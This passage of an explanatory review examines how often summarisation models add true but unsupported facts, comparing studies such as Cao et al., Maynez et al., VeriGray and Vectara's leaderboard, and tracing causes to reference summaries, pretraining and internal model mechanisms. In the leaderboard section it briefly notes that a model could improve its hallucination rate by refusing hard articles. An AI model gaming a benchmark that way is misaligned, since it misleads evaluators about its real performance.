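Of the 862 extrinsic entities, 441 (51%) were true. Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the unsupported entities were true, but this holds only if intrinsic errors are excluded. If they are included, the share is 441 of 917, or 48%. Both shares are several times what Maynez and colleagues found for whole summaries.

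The annotators agreed well on a subset of 800 entities, with a kappa of 0.81 and an average of 93% of them choosing the majority label. Careless labelling is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the studies.

The share of additions that were true averaged 51%, but it also differed widely between types of entity. Cao and colleagues report each type's share of the true additions and its share of the others. Combining those shares with the totals above gives a rough estimate of how often each type of addition was true.

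| Type of entity | Share of the true additions | Share of the other additions | Estimated chance that an addition is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, cities and states | 21.8% | 8.5% | 73% |
| Organisations | 18.4% | 7.9% | 71% |
| People | 33.2% | 20.3% | 63% |
| Dates | 9.1% | 31.7% | 23% |
| Numbers | 3.6% | 13.0% | 23% |

The countries and organisations that BART added were usually right, but the dates and numbers it added were usually wrong, or at least nobody could confirm them. This makes sense because a place name often follows from other details in the story. Someone who knows that a wedding took place in Provence also knows that it was in France, but not which day it was. But the labelling rule may exaggerate the difference, since the exact date or number in a small local story can be hard to find online.

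### Getting from a half to a tenth

An example from Cao and colleagues shows how the same sentence can score well in one study and badly in the other. BART's summary says that "Oscar-winning actress Keira Knightley and British musician James Righton" married in a small ceremony in France. The article says the wedding was in Mazan, Provence, but does not directly state the country or Righton's nationality. Cao and colleagues checked both details and found them true. But Knightley had only been nominated for an Oscar. A count of entities would therefore include two true additions from this summary, while the rules of Maynez and colleagues would class the whole sentence as false.

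Maynez and colleagues give a similar example from a version of GPT that they left out of the human study because it scored badly on automatic measures. Its summary of the Goldsmith article mentions the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct, though it isn't in the article. But the summary also invents a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, so they count the summary as not factual.

The published labels cannot be used to separate the true parts of a summary from the false ones. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, the annotators marked unsupported passages word by word but gave a single yes-or-no judgement of truth for the whole summary. The marked passages can also be long. In the card's example, an annotator marked a whole sentence as one extrinsic addition. It says that the golfer Rory McIlroy will take a one-shot lead into the final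 round of a tournament after a three-under round. A mistake about the player, the lead, the stage of the tournament or the score would make the sentence false.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap comes from counting summaries instead of entities. In the data of Cao and colleagues, the average summary has 862/800 ≈ 1.08 extrinsic entities, of which 421/800 ≈ 0.53 are not shown to be true. Suppose these entities are scattered at random, so that the number in a summary follows a Poisson distribution. The share of summaries with at least one extrinsic entity is then

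$$1 - e^{-1.08} \approx 0.66$$

and the share with at least one, all of them true, is

$$e^{-0.53} - e^{-1.08} \approx 0.25$$

If Cao and colleagues had judged whole summaries by their added entities, the true share would have fallen from 51% to somewhere around 38% (0.25 / 0.66). The exact figure doesn't mean much, because real additions are probably not scattered at random. But it is still well above the 11% that Maynez and colleagues found for their best system, so something else must explain the rest of the gap.

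Part of the explanation is that a verdict on a whole summary also covers mistakes outside the added entities, such as an invented event or a wrong verb. "Oscar-winning" is one such mistake if the annotators didn't treat "Oscar" as an entity. *CLIFF* (2021), which excluded true additions, still reports at least one extrinsic error in 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries. Under the random-scatter calculation, only 41% of summaries would contain a false or unverified entity. The samples and annotators differ, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if many false additions involve no entity.

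BART was also a much better summariser than the systems in the earlier study. *Focus Attention* (2021) reports ROUGE-1 scores, which are based on single-word matches, of 45.1 for BART, 31.9 for the convolutional network and 29.7 for the pointer-generator on the full XSum test set. The system with BERT scored 38.4 on the 500 articles that Maynez and colleagues used. Some of the older systems' output was barely usable. The convolutional network wrote that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had "collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine", and the annotators found 17.7% of its summaries incoherent, compared with 9.5% for the system with BERT.

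The results of Maynez and colleagues suggest that better models make more true additions. Their two Transformers had the same size and general design, and differed mainly in whether they started from BERT. With BERT, 7.8% of the summaries were unfaithful but true, compared with 4.6% without it. BART, which was stronger still, probably continued this trend, but neither team annotated summaries from both BART and the BERT-based model, so nobody can say how much of the gap this trend accounts for.

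The strict rules about evidence probably explain less. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if all three annotators judged it true, but the annotators nearly always agreed about truth, so a majority vote would probably have added few summaries to the count. Both teams also counted claims that nobody could verify as not factual. This lowers the true share in both studies, but it has a larger effect when whole summaries are judged, because one unverifiable detail makes the whole summary count as not factual.

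*MiRANews* (2021), a small third study, includes a manual check of individual claims, not just entities, in 30 summaries from a different news collection. A version of BART that saw only one article at a time made ten extrinsic additions, of which seven were false and three were true. The true share, 30 per cent, falls between the tenth and the half in the other two studies, but with only ten additions, it could easily be off by a factor of two.

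### Additions that neither study could count

Cao and colleagues say that their method is limited to entities and that they would like to extend it to any passage of text. Their 51% is therefore the share of added names, dates and numbers that were true, and it may not hold for other additions. Their annotators would not have labelled anything in the words "who has diabetes" in the insulin example, or in a cause or motive that the article leaves out. The 51% also excludes true intrinsic statements, because the annotators gave intrinsic errors a separate label and did not record whether any were true.

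Maynez and colleagues could detect every kind of addition because their annotators were free to mark any words. But each summary received only one verdict on truth, so a true addition was not counted if the same summary also contained a mistake.

Combining the two sets of labels doesn't show what share of all unsupported statements were true. Cao and colleagues converted the older labels into entity labels to test their detector. They treated every entity in a true summary as factual. In a false summary, they treated an entity as non-factual if it was inside a passage marked as extrinsic and did not appear in the article. Under this rule, the correct "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldwin would be labelled non-factual if an annotator had marked it as extrinsic. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the converted labels are noisy. To find the share, someone would have had to split each summary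 into separate claims and check whether each was supported by the article and whether it was true.

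## Do current language models still add things the source does not say?

BART learned to summarise from articles paired with summaries, and many of those summaries contained facts that the articles did not. Today's language models don't need such pairs. A user pastes in a text and asks for a summary, often telling the model to use nothing else.

Current language models still add things the source does not say. Ding and colleagues published a set of labelled summaries called VeriGray in 2025. About 6% of the sentences in it by OpenAI's GPT-5 were fabricated or contradicted the source, and up to another 16% needed outside knowledge to confirm. Newer models seem to make fewer plain mistakes than BART, and more of what they add seems to be plausible or true.

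### Conclusions that no speaker states

In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024), Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarise everyday conversations. Their prompt asked for a summary but did not tell the models to keep to the text. In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny. She can't, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary mentions "their son Johnny", although neither of them calls him that. He probably is their son, but he could be Greg's child from an earlier marriage.

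The researchers call this a circumstantial inference, meaning a conclusion that the conversation makes plausible but does not directly support. They explain it with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Two parents have no reason to tell each other whose son Johnny is, but an outsider reading the summary doesn't know, so the model adds it. A check on names would miss the addition, because "Johnny" is in the conversation and "son" is not a name.

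Two linguists marked the passages in each summary that the conversation contradicted or did not support, and one of the researchers sorted them by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage. Ferracane and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found errors in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries.

Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by the two language models, but only 1% of BART's. More than half of BART's errors were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, compared with 17% for the language models. The error labels for BART's summaries came from two earlier benchmarks, whose annotators may have marked fewer inferences as errors. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

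The 38% excludes facts about the wider world, which form a separate class. For example, a speaker in one conversation plans to vote for Biden, and the name appears as "Joe Biden" in the summary, much as BART expanded "Mr Juncker".

The study can't show how many of the inferences were true, because linguists made up many of the conversations for research and there is no real family to ask about Johnny. In a real conversation, the inference would be either true or false, and which one could matter a great deal. Ferracane and colleagues give the example of a model that processes a conversation between a doctor and patient about blood sugar and concludes that the patient has diabetes, which is the same inference as in the insulin summary.

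### Benign and questionable additions

Anyone who counts errors has to decide how to treat additions that few readers would object to. FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark of summaries by ten language models, labels them separately. According to Ding and colleagues, an addition is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. It is "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about how to classify it, and "unwanted" if it is a clear error.

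The "benign" label is therefore broader than "true but unsupported". An annotator could also apply it to a conclusion that follows logically from the source alone, even though such a conclusion is faithful.

Ding and colleagues reviewed some of the FaithBench labels and disagreed with several. One passage says the Booker Prize is in its 46th year but doesn't give the date. A summary referred to the 2014 shortlist, and every annotator accepted the sentence as consistent with the passage. The date is correct, but a reader can only confirm it by looking up when the prize began.

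Another passage describes an explosion at a chemical plant in July 2013, and the summary calls it "the last one". Two of three annotators chose "questionable". Ding and colleagues say that it takes outside knowledge to tell whether there had been a more recent explosion. The summary adds only the ordinary word "last", and every name and date is in the source.

The annotators disagreed more over the claim that the golfer Camilo Villegas had tied a record with two holes-in-one. One of four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable. Ding and colleagues consider it wrong, because the record was for the five holes-in-one that all the players had scored that day. These cases show how much the middle labels leave to individual judgement. They can't be used to estimate how often FaithBench's annotators went wrong, because Ding and colleagues chose them to illustrate bad labels.

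### Counting sentences that need outside knowledge

VeriGray replaces the label "benign" with a question that an annotator can research. Ding and colleagues took documents from FaithBench, discarded the old labels and dropped documents that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries. They kept the existing summaries and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This gave them 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences.

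Two graduate students labelled the sentences using a decision tree. They first asked whether a sentence stated any fact. ("Would you like to learn more?" does not.) If it did, they looked for support in the document. If the document didn't fully support the sentence, they searched the web, and could label it Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable page that supplied the missing support. For the Nicklaus summary, that page was Wikipedia's article on the Augusta National Golf Club, where the Masters is played. They labelled a sentence that still lacked support either Contradicting or Fabricated.

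A sentence is labeled Ambiguous when different readings of it would get different labels. For example, one summary says that a plant moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

| Label | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | 13% |
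| Out-Dependent | 9% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Contradicting | about 3% |

The few remaining sentences state no fact. Altogether, 74% of the sentences were faithful, about 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document, and 9% needed outside knowledge. Some of the contradictions would pass any check on names and numbers. For example, one document says the fighter Jose Aldo will defend his title for the eighth time against Conor McGregor, but a summary calls the fight McGregor's eighth defence.

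The rates varied widely between models. Fabricated and contradicting sentences made up 32% of the total for Qwen3-8B, 6% for GPT-5 and 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older of the two large commercial models. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of sentences in the two middle classes, ambiguous and Out-Dependent, at 16%. Most of that 16% is probably Out-Dependent, since ambiguous sentences were rare overall.

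How GPT-5 looks depends heavily on what one counts. If only fabrications and contradictions count, its rate is 6%. If everything outside the two supported classes counts, it is about 22%. The difference is larger still for whole summaries. The average summary in VeriGray has five sentences. If GPT-5's summaries are about that long and each sentence carries the same independent risk, the share of summaries with at least one fabricated or contradicting sentence is

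$$1 - (1 - 0.06)^5 \approx 0.27$$

and the share with at least one sentence of any of these kinds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.22)^5 \approx 0.71$$

Ding and colleagues found that an unfaithful sentence hardly changes the chance that the next one is unfaithful, so we can reasonably treat errors in different sentences as independent. On that assumption, a lenient reader would object to about a quarter of GPT-5's summaries of these documents, and a strict reader to about seven in ten.

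The labels also allow a rough comparison with the older studies. Across all the models in VeriGray, about 38% (9 of every 24) of the sentences labeled Out-Dependent, Fabricated or Contradicting are Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, the share could be as high as 73% (16 of every 22). Maynez and colleagues found that 11% of their best system's unfaithful summaries were true, and Cao and colleagues found that about half of the entities BART added were true. The studies use different units, but judging whole sentences should make VeriGray's share lower than counting entities would. Additions by the better models therefore seem likely to be true more often than BART's were.

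These additions appeared even though the models were prompted to stick to answers provided "solely by the text in the passage". The percentages are not everyday rates, because FaithBench deliberately used examples on which automatic detectors disagreed, since obvious errors need less human attention. That selection also makes it harder to compare models, because the older models' summaries helped determine which passages were included, while GPT-5 wrote its summaries afterwards.

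The quality checks were also uneven, so the true share may be somewhat below 9%. After a second annotator had reviewed every label, Ding and colleagues had five language models look for labelling mistakes and reviewed every sentence on which any model disagreed with the annotators. They excluded Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences from this step, so a sentence wrongly marked Out-Dependent was less likely to be caught.

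### Documents that nobody picked for difficulty

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, come closer to ordinary use. They sampled 25 documents from each of six collections: news, government reports, medical papers, booking conversations, interviews and meetings. They also translated all 150 into Chinese. Three annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors against the source. The scores below are percentages, where 100 means that no sentence had a factual error.

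| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5 | 77.1 |

Every model did six to nine points worse in Chinese, although the documents had the same content. All of these models date from 2024.

In the evaluation by Min and colleagues, about 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's English output counted as unfaithful, compared with 3% in VeriGray, even though VeriGray uses hard passages. Many of the documents Min and colleagues used are longer and more technical than a news story, which probably explains some of the difference. The scoring may matter just as much. VeriGray's 3% leaves out sentences that are true but need outside knowledge, while the score used by Min and colleagues has no separate category for them. If their annotators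 marked such sentences as errors, a model would lose points for adding true background.

Language models also helped the annotators label each sentence. One model wrote an argument that the sentence was faithful, another wrote an argument that it wasn't, and a third reviewed both and proposed a label. Min and colleagues found that the resulting labels matched those of two expert examiners with a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 80% for an earlier benchmark. An annotator who sees a proposed label may still lean towards it.

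### A leaderboard with one score

Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported output, publishes the best-known ongoing ranking of language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. The ranking began in 2023. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the original 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields including law, medicine and finance. Models must keep each summary to at most a fifth of the article's length.

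Rates rose sharply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3% of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Rates were higher for longer articles and for more technical ones.

Surprisingly, Google's small, cheap model did much better than its most capable one, but Vectara's leaderboard can't show whether more capable models invent more. Vectara's own detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. A summary that adds "in Paris" counts the same as one that adds a bomb threat if both score below 0.5. In VeriGray, GPT-5 had more than twice as many sentences in the middle classes as fabricated or contradicting ones. Some of its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard could therefore come from true additions, but a single score doesn't show how much.

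The prompt is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness. It forbids "internal knowledge", which rules out "in Paris", and also tells the model not to infer. A summary that adds up the deaths in the article about the fire breaks the second rule, even though it is faithful. Whether this lowers the model's score depends on the detector, and Vectara's researchers acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that detectors still have difficulty identifying hallucinations accurately.

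The leaderboard calculates each model's rate only from the articles that the model summarises. A model could improve its rate by refusing hard articles, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answers. Its list of the best 25 includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time.

### Measurements from 2026

The models in those launch results are now about a year old. Developers publish figures for newer ones, but these can be hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) used archived copies of the web page to track changes to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The model's stated hallucination rate was 4.2% at first and 2% about three hours later. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said its changes gave the best estimate of the performance users would get. A general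 hallucination rate also doesn't measure how often a model adds to a source, because it may count false answers to questions that came with no source.

Studies that compare summaries with their sources often put true and false additions under one label. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examines web browsers with a built-in language model that can summarise news pages. GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and labelled them as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, based only on the article. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of the 880 sentences that people also checked. But the "unverifiable" label includes both correct background information and invented quotations.

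*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) concerns systems that retrieve documents and have a model answer from them, a task close to summarising. Annotators could mark a sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, but the benchmark merges these labels into one yes-or-no verdict for each response. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, while pairs who agreed with each other were right 89% of the time. If single annotators are wrong on about one sentence in four, a difference of a few points between two models may mean very little unless several people have judged each sentence.

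People seem to find it harder to judge whether a summary is faithful than whether it covers the main points. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators agreed more when matching key facts to summary sentences (Fleiss's kappa of 0.86) than when checking a summary's facts against the conversation (0.63). Min and colleagues found a similar gap on a related scale, with 0.79 for the first task and 0.58 for the second. The annotators in the 2026 study could consult language models in difficult cases if they asked at least three, so 0.63 may overstate how much people would agree without that help.

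*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* comes closest to separating the two kinds of addition in recent summaries, because it checks claims both with and without outside sources. It calls a claim a "genuine hallucination" only if no credible source can verify it. However, automatic programs do the checking. If they wrongly reject a paraphrase when they have only the document, a faithful claim can be mistaken for one that is true but unsupported.

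## Where do the true additions come from?

True additions have three main causes. Reference summaries teach a model to add outside facts, training stores facts in its weights, and the source contains clues to facts its writer left out. These causes often work together. For example, to turn "Mazan, Provence" into "France", a model needs the place name in the article, the knowledge that Provence is in France, and a learned tendency to name the country.

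The same combination can also produce false additions, which provide much of the evidence about causes because they are easier to trace. For example, if an article calls Joe Biden president and the summary calls him vice president, the title cannot have come from the article.

### Learning from reference summaries

BART and similar summarisers learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from large amounts of general text. In fine-tuning, it learns from articles paired with reference summaries, usually by maximising

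$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, S)$$

Here S is the source, r_t is the t-th token of the reference summary, and L is the summary's length. The model is rewarded for giving each reference token a high probability, whether or not the source supports it. In the XSum example about a plane that landed "on a beach in Portugal", the model scores better the more probability it gives to "Portugal", even though the source doesn't name the country. One such pair has little effect on the model, but Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in about three-quarters of the XSum references they checked.

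Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, reject the common view that models add outside facts because they have learned badly. They measured how much outside knowledge the reference summaries require. They used Google's language software to find the names in each article and its reference summary, and to match them to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that "USA" and "the States" counted as the same country. In XSum, 59.9% of the place names in the reference summaries did not appear in the article.

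They then collected the Wikidata facts whose subject is named in the article and searched them for the missing places. The table shows what share of the references' place names they found.

| Where they looked | XSum | CNN/DailyMail subset |
|---|---|---|
| The article alone | 40.1% | 52.3% |
| The article and facts one step away | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| Up to two steps away | 60.2% | 66.1% |
| Up to three steps away | 60.3% | 66.2% |

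(The subset contains only pairs whose reference has a place name that the article lacks, so it overstates how often this happens in CNN/DailyMail.)

One of the XSum articles reports a fire at a company called Plasgran in Wimblington. The reference summary mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire, but the article mentions neither plastics nor the county. Wikidata links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire as its historic county, and Plasgran to plastic recycling as its industry. Each link is a single step. A two-step example would go from Barack Obama to his birthplace, Honolulu, and then to Hawaii.

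A second step adds only 0.4 percentage points on XSum, while raising the average number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365. Most of the missing places that Wikidata can supply are therefore closely tied to something in the article, as one would expect when a journalist adds a county or country. But with 790 facts to search, some matches may be accidental, and Dong and colleagues point out that a linked fact isn't necessarily relevant. About 40% of the place names remain unexplained after three steps, partly because Wikidata has many gaps.

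### Giving a summariser the missing facts

If summarisers need these facts, supplying them should improve the summaries. Dong and colleagues first tried adding facts to the end of each XSum article before the T5 model summarised it. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1 and the FactCC detector.

| Text added to the article | ROUGE-1 | FactCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.67 | 23.71 |
| Random words | 44.40 | 23.72 |
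| Random facts | 44.59 | 24.11 |
| Facts about places linked to the article | 44.83 | 24.15 |

Adding random words raised ROUGE-1 by 0.73 points, compared with 1.16 points for adding relevant facts. Relevant facts raised scores only slightly more than random facts did, by 0.24 points on ROUGE-1 and 0.04 on FactCC. A higher score after adding facts is therefore weak evidence that the model used them.

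Their second method revised the names in a finished summary. A program blanked out the names that T5 had written, and another model, FILM, filled the blanks using a built-in memory of database facts. T5 had put the Wimblington fire in Oxfordshire, and FILM changed this to Cambridgeshire.

On XSum, T5 on its own was already right on 68.7% of the place names that were not in the article, counting a name as right if it matched the reference. A reviser with the fact memory raised this to 73.4%. A reviser without it made no difference, which suggests that the facts helped. On the CNN/DailyMail subset, the gain was less than one point (29.6% to 30.3%).

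FILM also made other kinds of names less accurate. On XSum, accuracy for people who were not in the article fell from 80.0% to 76.1%, and for organisations from 66.8% to 50.1%. Three annotators made 288 judgements comparing the old and new names. They preferred the new name in 26.7% of cases and the old one in 22.3%, and judged both wrong in 31.3%. The improvement is statistically significant but small. The summaries also became slightly less faithful by automatic measures, as expected when a model adds outside facts.

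### Tracing facts to the fine-tuning data

A model can learn a fact in pre-training or in fine-tuning. To find out which stage supplied BART's true additions, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BART on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail. They gave each copy an article and a summary with one entity blanked out, then recorded the probability the copy assigned to that entity. Because both copies had the same pre-training, any difference between them had to come from fine-tuning.

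The two copies gave similar probabilities to entities that the article supported. Many true additions, however, got a high probability from the XSum copy and a very low one from the CNN/DailyMail copy. For an entity e, Cao and colleagues measured the difference as

$$\sigma(e) = \log \frac{P_{\text{XSum}}(e)}{P_{\text{CNN/DM}}(e)}$$

If the logarithm is natural, a value of 5 means the XSum copy gave the entity about 150 times the probability. The paper then took the ten most similar articles from each training set and counted how often the entity appeared in those examples.

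| True additions | Average appearances in XSum | Average appearances in CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| σ of 5 or more | 2.19 | 0.77 |
| σ of 0 or less | 2.85 | 2.46 |

Entities that only the XSum-trained BART rated as likely were nearly three times as common in similar XSum examples, so BART probably learned many of these facts from XSum itself. The probabilities alone would not show this, because training on CNN/DailyMail teaches a model to copy from the article. The BART trained on CNN/DailyMail may have learned a fact and still given it a low probability because the article didn't mention it. The counts strengthen the case, but they are averages and don't prove where any particular fact came from.

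*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) separates the two stages in another way, by testing what models predict without the article. Some word pairs in XSum summaries seemed to come from fine-tuning, and these were much more common in XSum's training summaries than in CNN/DailyMail's. On CNN/DailyMail, the pre-trained model sometimes predicted the next word of a summary with high confidence even before fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the model had probably memorised some of the articles and their summaries.

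### Facts that went out of date

A fact that a model learned in training may no longer be true when someone uses the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, tested this with TempoSum, a collection of BBC and CNN articles from 2010 to 2022. They chose articles about politicians whose positions had changed and looked for old titles in the summaries. The summariser PEGASUS, whose training data ended before 2020, wrote "Vice President Joe Biden" both for an article from 2015, when the title was correct, and for one from 2021 that called him president.

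In another example, a 2020 article mentions "the prime minister" and, separately, Boris Johnson. PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron" in its summary. Cheang and colleagues think the model had learned to associate the title with Cameron from the XSum references, where the two often occur together. If the article had been from 2015 and left out Cameron's name, the same association would have produced a true addition.

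They compared PEGASUS with a Transformer without pre-training. The table gives the share of summaries that contained outdated information, for articles from 2020 to 2022.

| Training summaries | PEGASUS | Transformer without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, tested on BBC articles | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail, tested on CNN articles | 3.9% | 4.7% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude from the BBC figures that pre-training encourages outdated additions. The evidence is weak, since the percentages appear to correspond to 43 and 36 summaries out of 108. The difference between the two rows is much larger and fits the view that XSum's references teach a model to rely on memory, although the news sites differ too. The Transformer without pre-training must also have learned its outdated facts from the fine-tuning data, which supports what Cao and colleagues found about true additions.

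Pre-training clearly helped. On the newer BBC articles, 67.6% of the plain Transformer's summaries contained material that nobody could verify or that made no grammatical sense, compared with 24.1% for the pre-trained PEGASUS.

### Nationalities guessed from names

Some additions depend on an association instead of a specific fact. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies and replaced each person's name with one from another country. They left the rest of the text, including the nationality, unchanged. One altered biography described Naoki Tsukahara as a former athlete from France. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

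They also asked BART, before any fine-tuning, to complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" with a country.

| Region of the new name | Summaries that gave the nationality suggested by the name | Names for which pre-trained BART predicted the right country |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 54.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 71.2% |

The more strongly pre-trained BART associated a country's names with that country, the more often its summaries gave the wrong nationality, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across individual countries. The effect also appeared with names from another list, so it was not limited to people whose Wikipedia articles might have been in BART's training data. With those names, the error rate was 26% for China and 32% for Vietnam, compared with 4% for Germany and 2% for France.

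Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail or *New York Times* summaries instead of XSum made these errors rarer, but the correlation remained strong (0.91 and 0.94). So pre-training seems to determine which nationalities a model adds, while fine-tuning affects how often it adds them. *AdvSumm* (2025) introduces a training method for reducing such biases. It reports significantly lower error rates than BART's for Asian names, though the rates rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

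These error rates don't apply to ordinary articles, because Ladhak and colleagues deliberately made the names misleading. If an ordinary article left out the nationality of someone named Naoki Tsukahara, a guess that he is Japanese would usually be right. The guess would still be based only on the name, so the summary would then contain a true but unsupported statement.

### Clues the writer left in the text

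Writers often leave out what most readers can infer. A writer who mentions "President Recep Tayyip Erdogan" hardly needs to add that the country is Turkey. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, show how strongly such clues can affect a summary. They replaced names throughout news articles and checked whether summarisers used the new ones.

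In one article, about a Canadian woman arrested for insulting the president, Song and colleagues changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. The article still mentioned Erdogan and the Turkish town of Kars. Four of the five summarisers wrote "Turkey", including three with training or decoding methods designed to make summaries more faithful. One of these four placed the arrest in Turkey but had the woman insult "the president of the Portballintrae province". Only Song and colleagues' own summariser, which they had trained on articles with replaced names, used the new name without mentioning Turkey.

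Calling "Turkey" a mistake here seems harsh, since a well-informed reader would probably also think of Turkey. If the original article had left the word out, the same inference would have produced a true addition.

Song and colleagues measured how much a replacement hurts with

$$M_{CL} = P(e_o \mid D_o, s_o) - P(e_c \mid D_c, s_c)$$

In the first term, D_o is the original article, e_o is the first token of the original name, and s_o is the part of the reference summary before it. The second term uses the altered article, the replacement name and the matching summary. A value of zero means the model predicts the new name as readily as the old one. The value was 0.73 for PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail. Both figures are high partly because Song and colleagues selected names for which the pre-trained model already showed a large gap.

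Adding altered articles to the training data, one for every ten originals, lowered the XSum figure to 0.13. Removing references with unmatched names lowered it only to 0.68. A summariser can therefore learn to follow an article that conflicts with its memory, but it seems to need examples of such conflicts.

### Additions when nothing conflicts

In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six newer language models facts about a topic from Wikipedia and asked them to "tell me about" it. They split each response into short statements, and a program checked whether the supplied text entailed each statement.

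For most of the models, about 30% of the English statements were not entailed by the source material, even when it was 50 sentences long. For the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, the figure was about 45%. Unentailed statements were more common towards the end of a response. The prompt invited background information, so these rates are probably higher than they would be if someone asked for a summary.

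Tao and colleagues also had Llama 3.2 90B summarise 232 meeting transcripts. With a plain prompt, 17% of the statements were not entailed. The share fell to 9% with a prompt to use only the supplied text and draw evenly on all parts of it. Instructions therefore affect how much a model adds, as fine-tuning data did for BART. The scores don't show whether the statements that were not entailed were remembered facts, new inferences or plain errors.

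### Inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the model. A language model computes each next word through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including any supplied document, and a feed-forward network then adds to the result. Many researchers believe these feed-forward networks store much of what the model learned in training.

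Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied both parts in Llama 2 7B, a small model, using responses written from supplied documents. For each attention head, they took the tenth of the document's tokens that received the most attention, and compared their internal representation with that of the word the model was writing. A close match suggests that the model was using the document. For the feed-forward network in layer l, they measured

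$$P^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q(x_{\text{before}}^{l}) \,\|\, q(x_{\text{after}}^{l})\right)$$

Here x is the model's internal state before and after the network acts, and q converts that state into a probability for every possible next word. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A high value means the network changed the prediction a lot, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that it added stored knowledge.

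Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 matched the document more closely in supported responses than in hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the feed-forward networks changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses. The heads usually attended to the right passage, but the model lost the information afterwards.

Sun and colleagues then disturbed the heads that copy from the document and amplified the later feed-forward networks. This made the words of correct responses less likely, significantly more so than doing the same to other heads and networks. The parts they targeted therefore help the model keep to a document. It is less certain that ordinary unsupported statements arise the same way, since the experiment damaged correct responses and used only one model. *LUMINA* (2025), which introduces a detector, also links hallucination to low use of the document and high use of internal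 knowledge.

In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider it too simple to explain additions as a conflict between the model's memory and the document. In five open models, they divided the probability of each word among seven sources, including the document, the user's question, the words already written and the feed-forward networks. They argue that a large contribution from stored knowledge is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. Their detector also treats a noun as a warning sign if the document contributed little to its probability.

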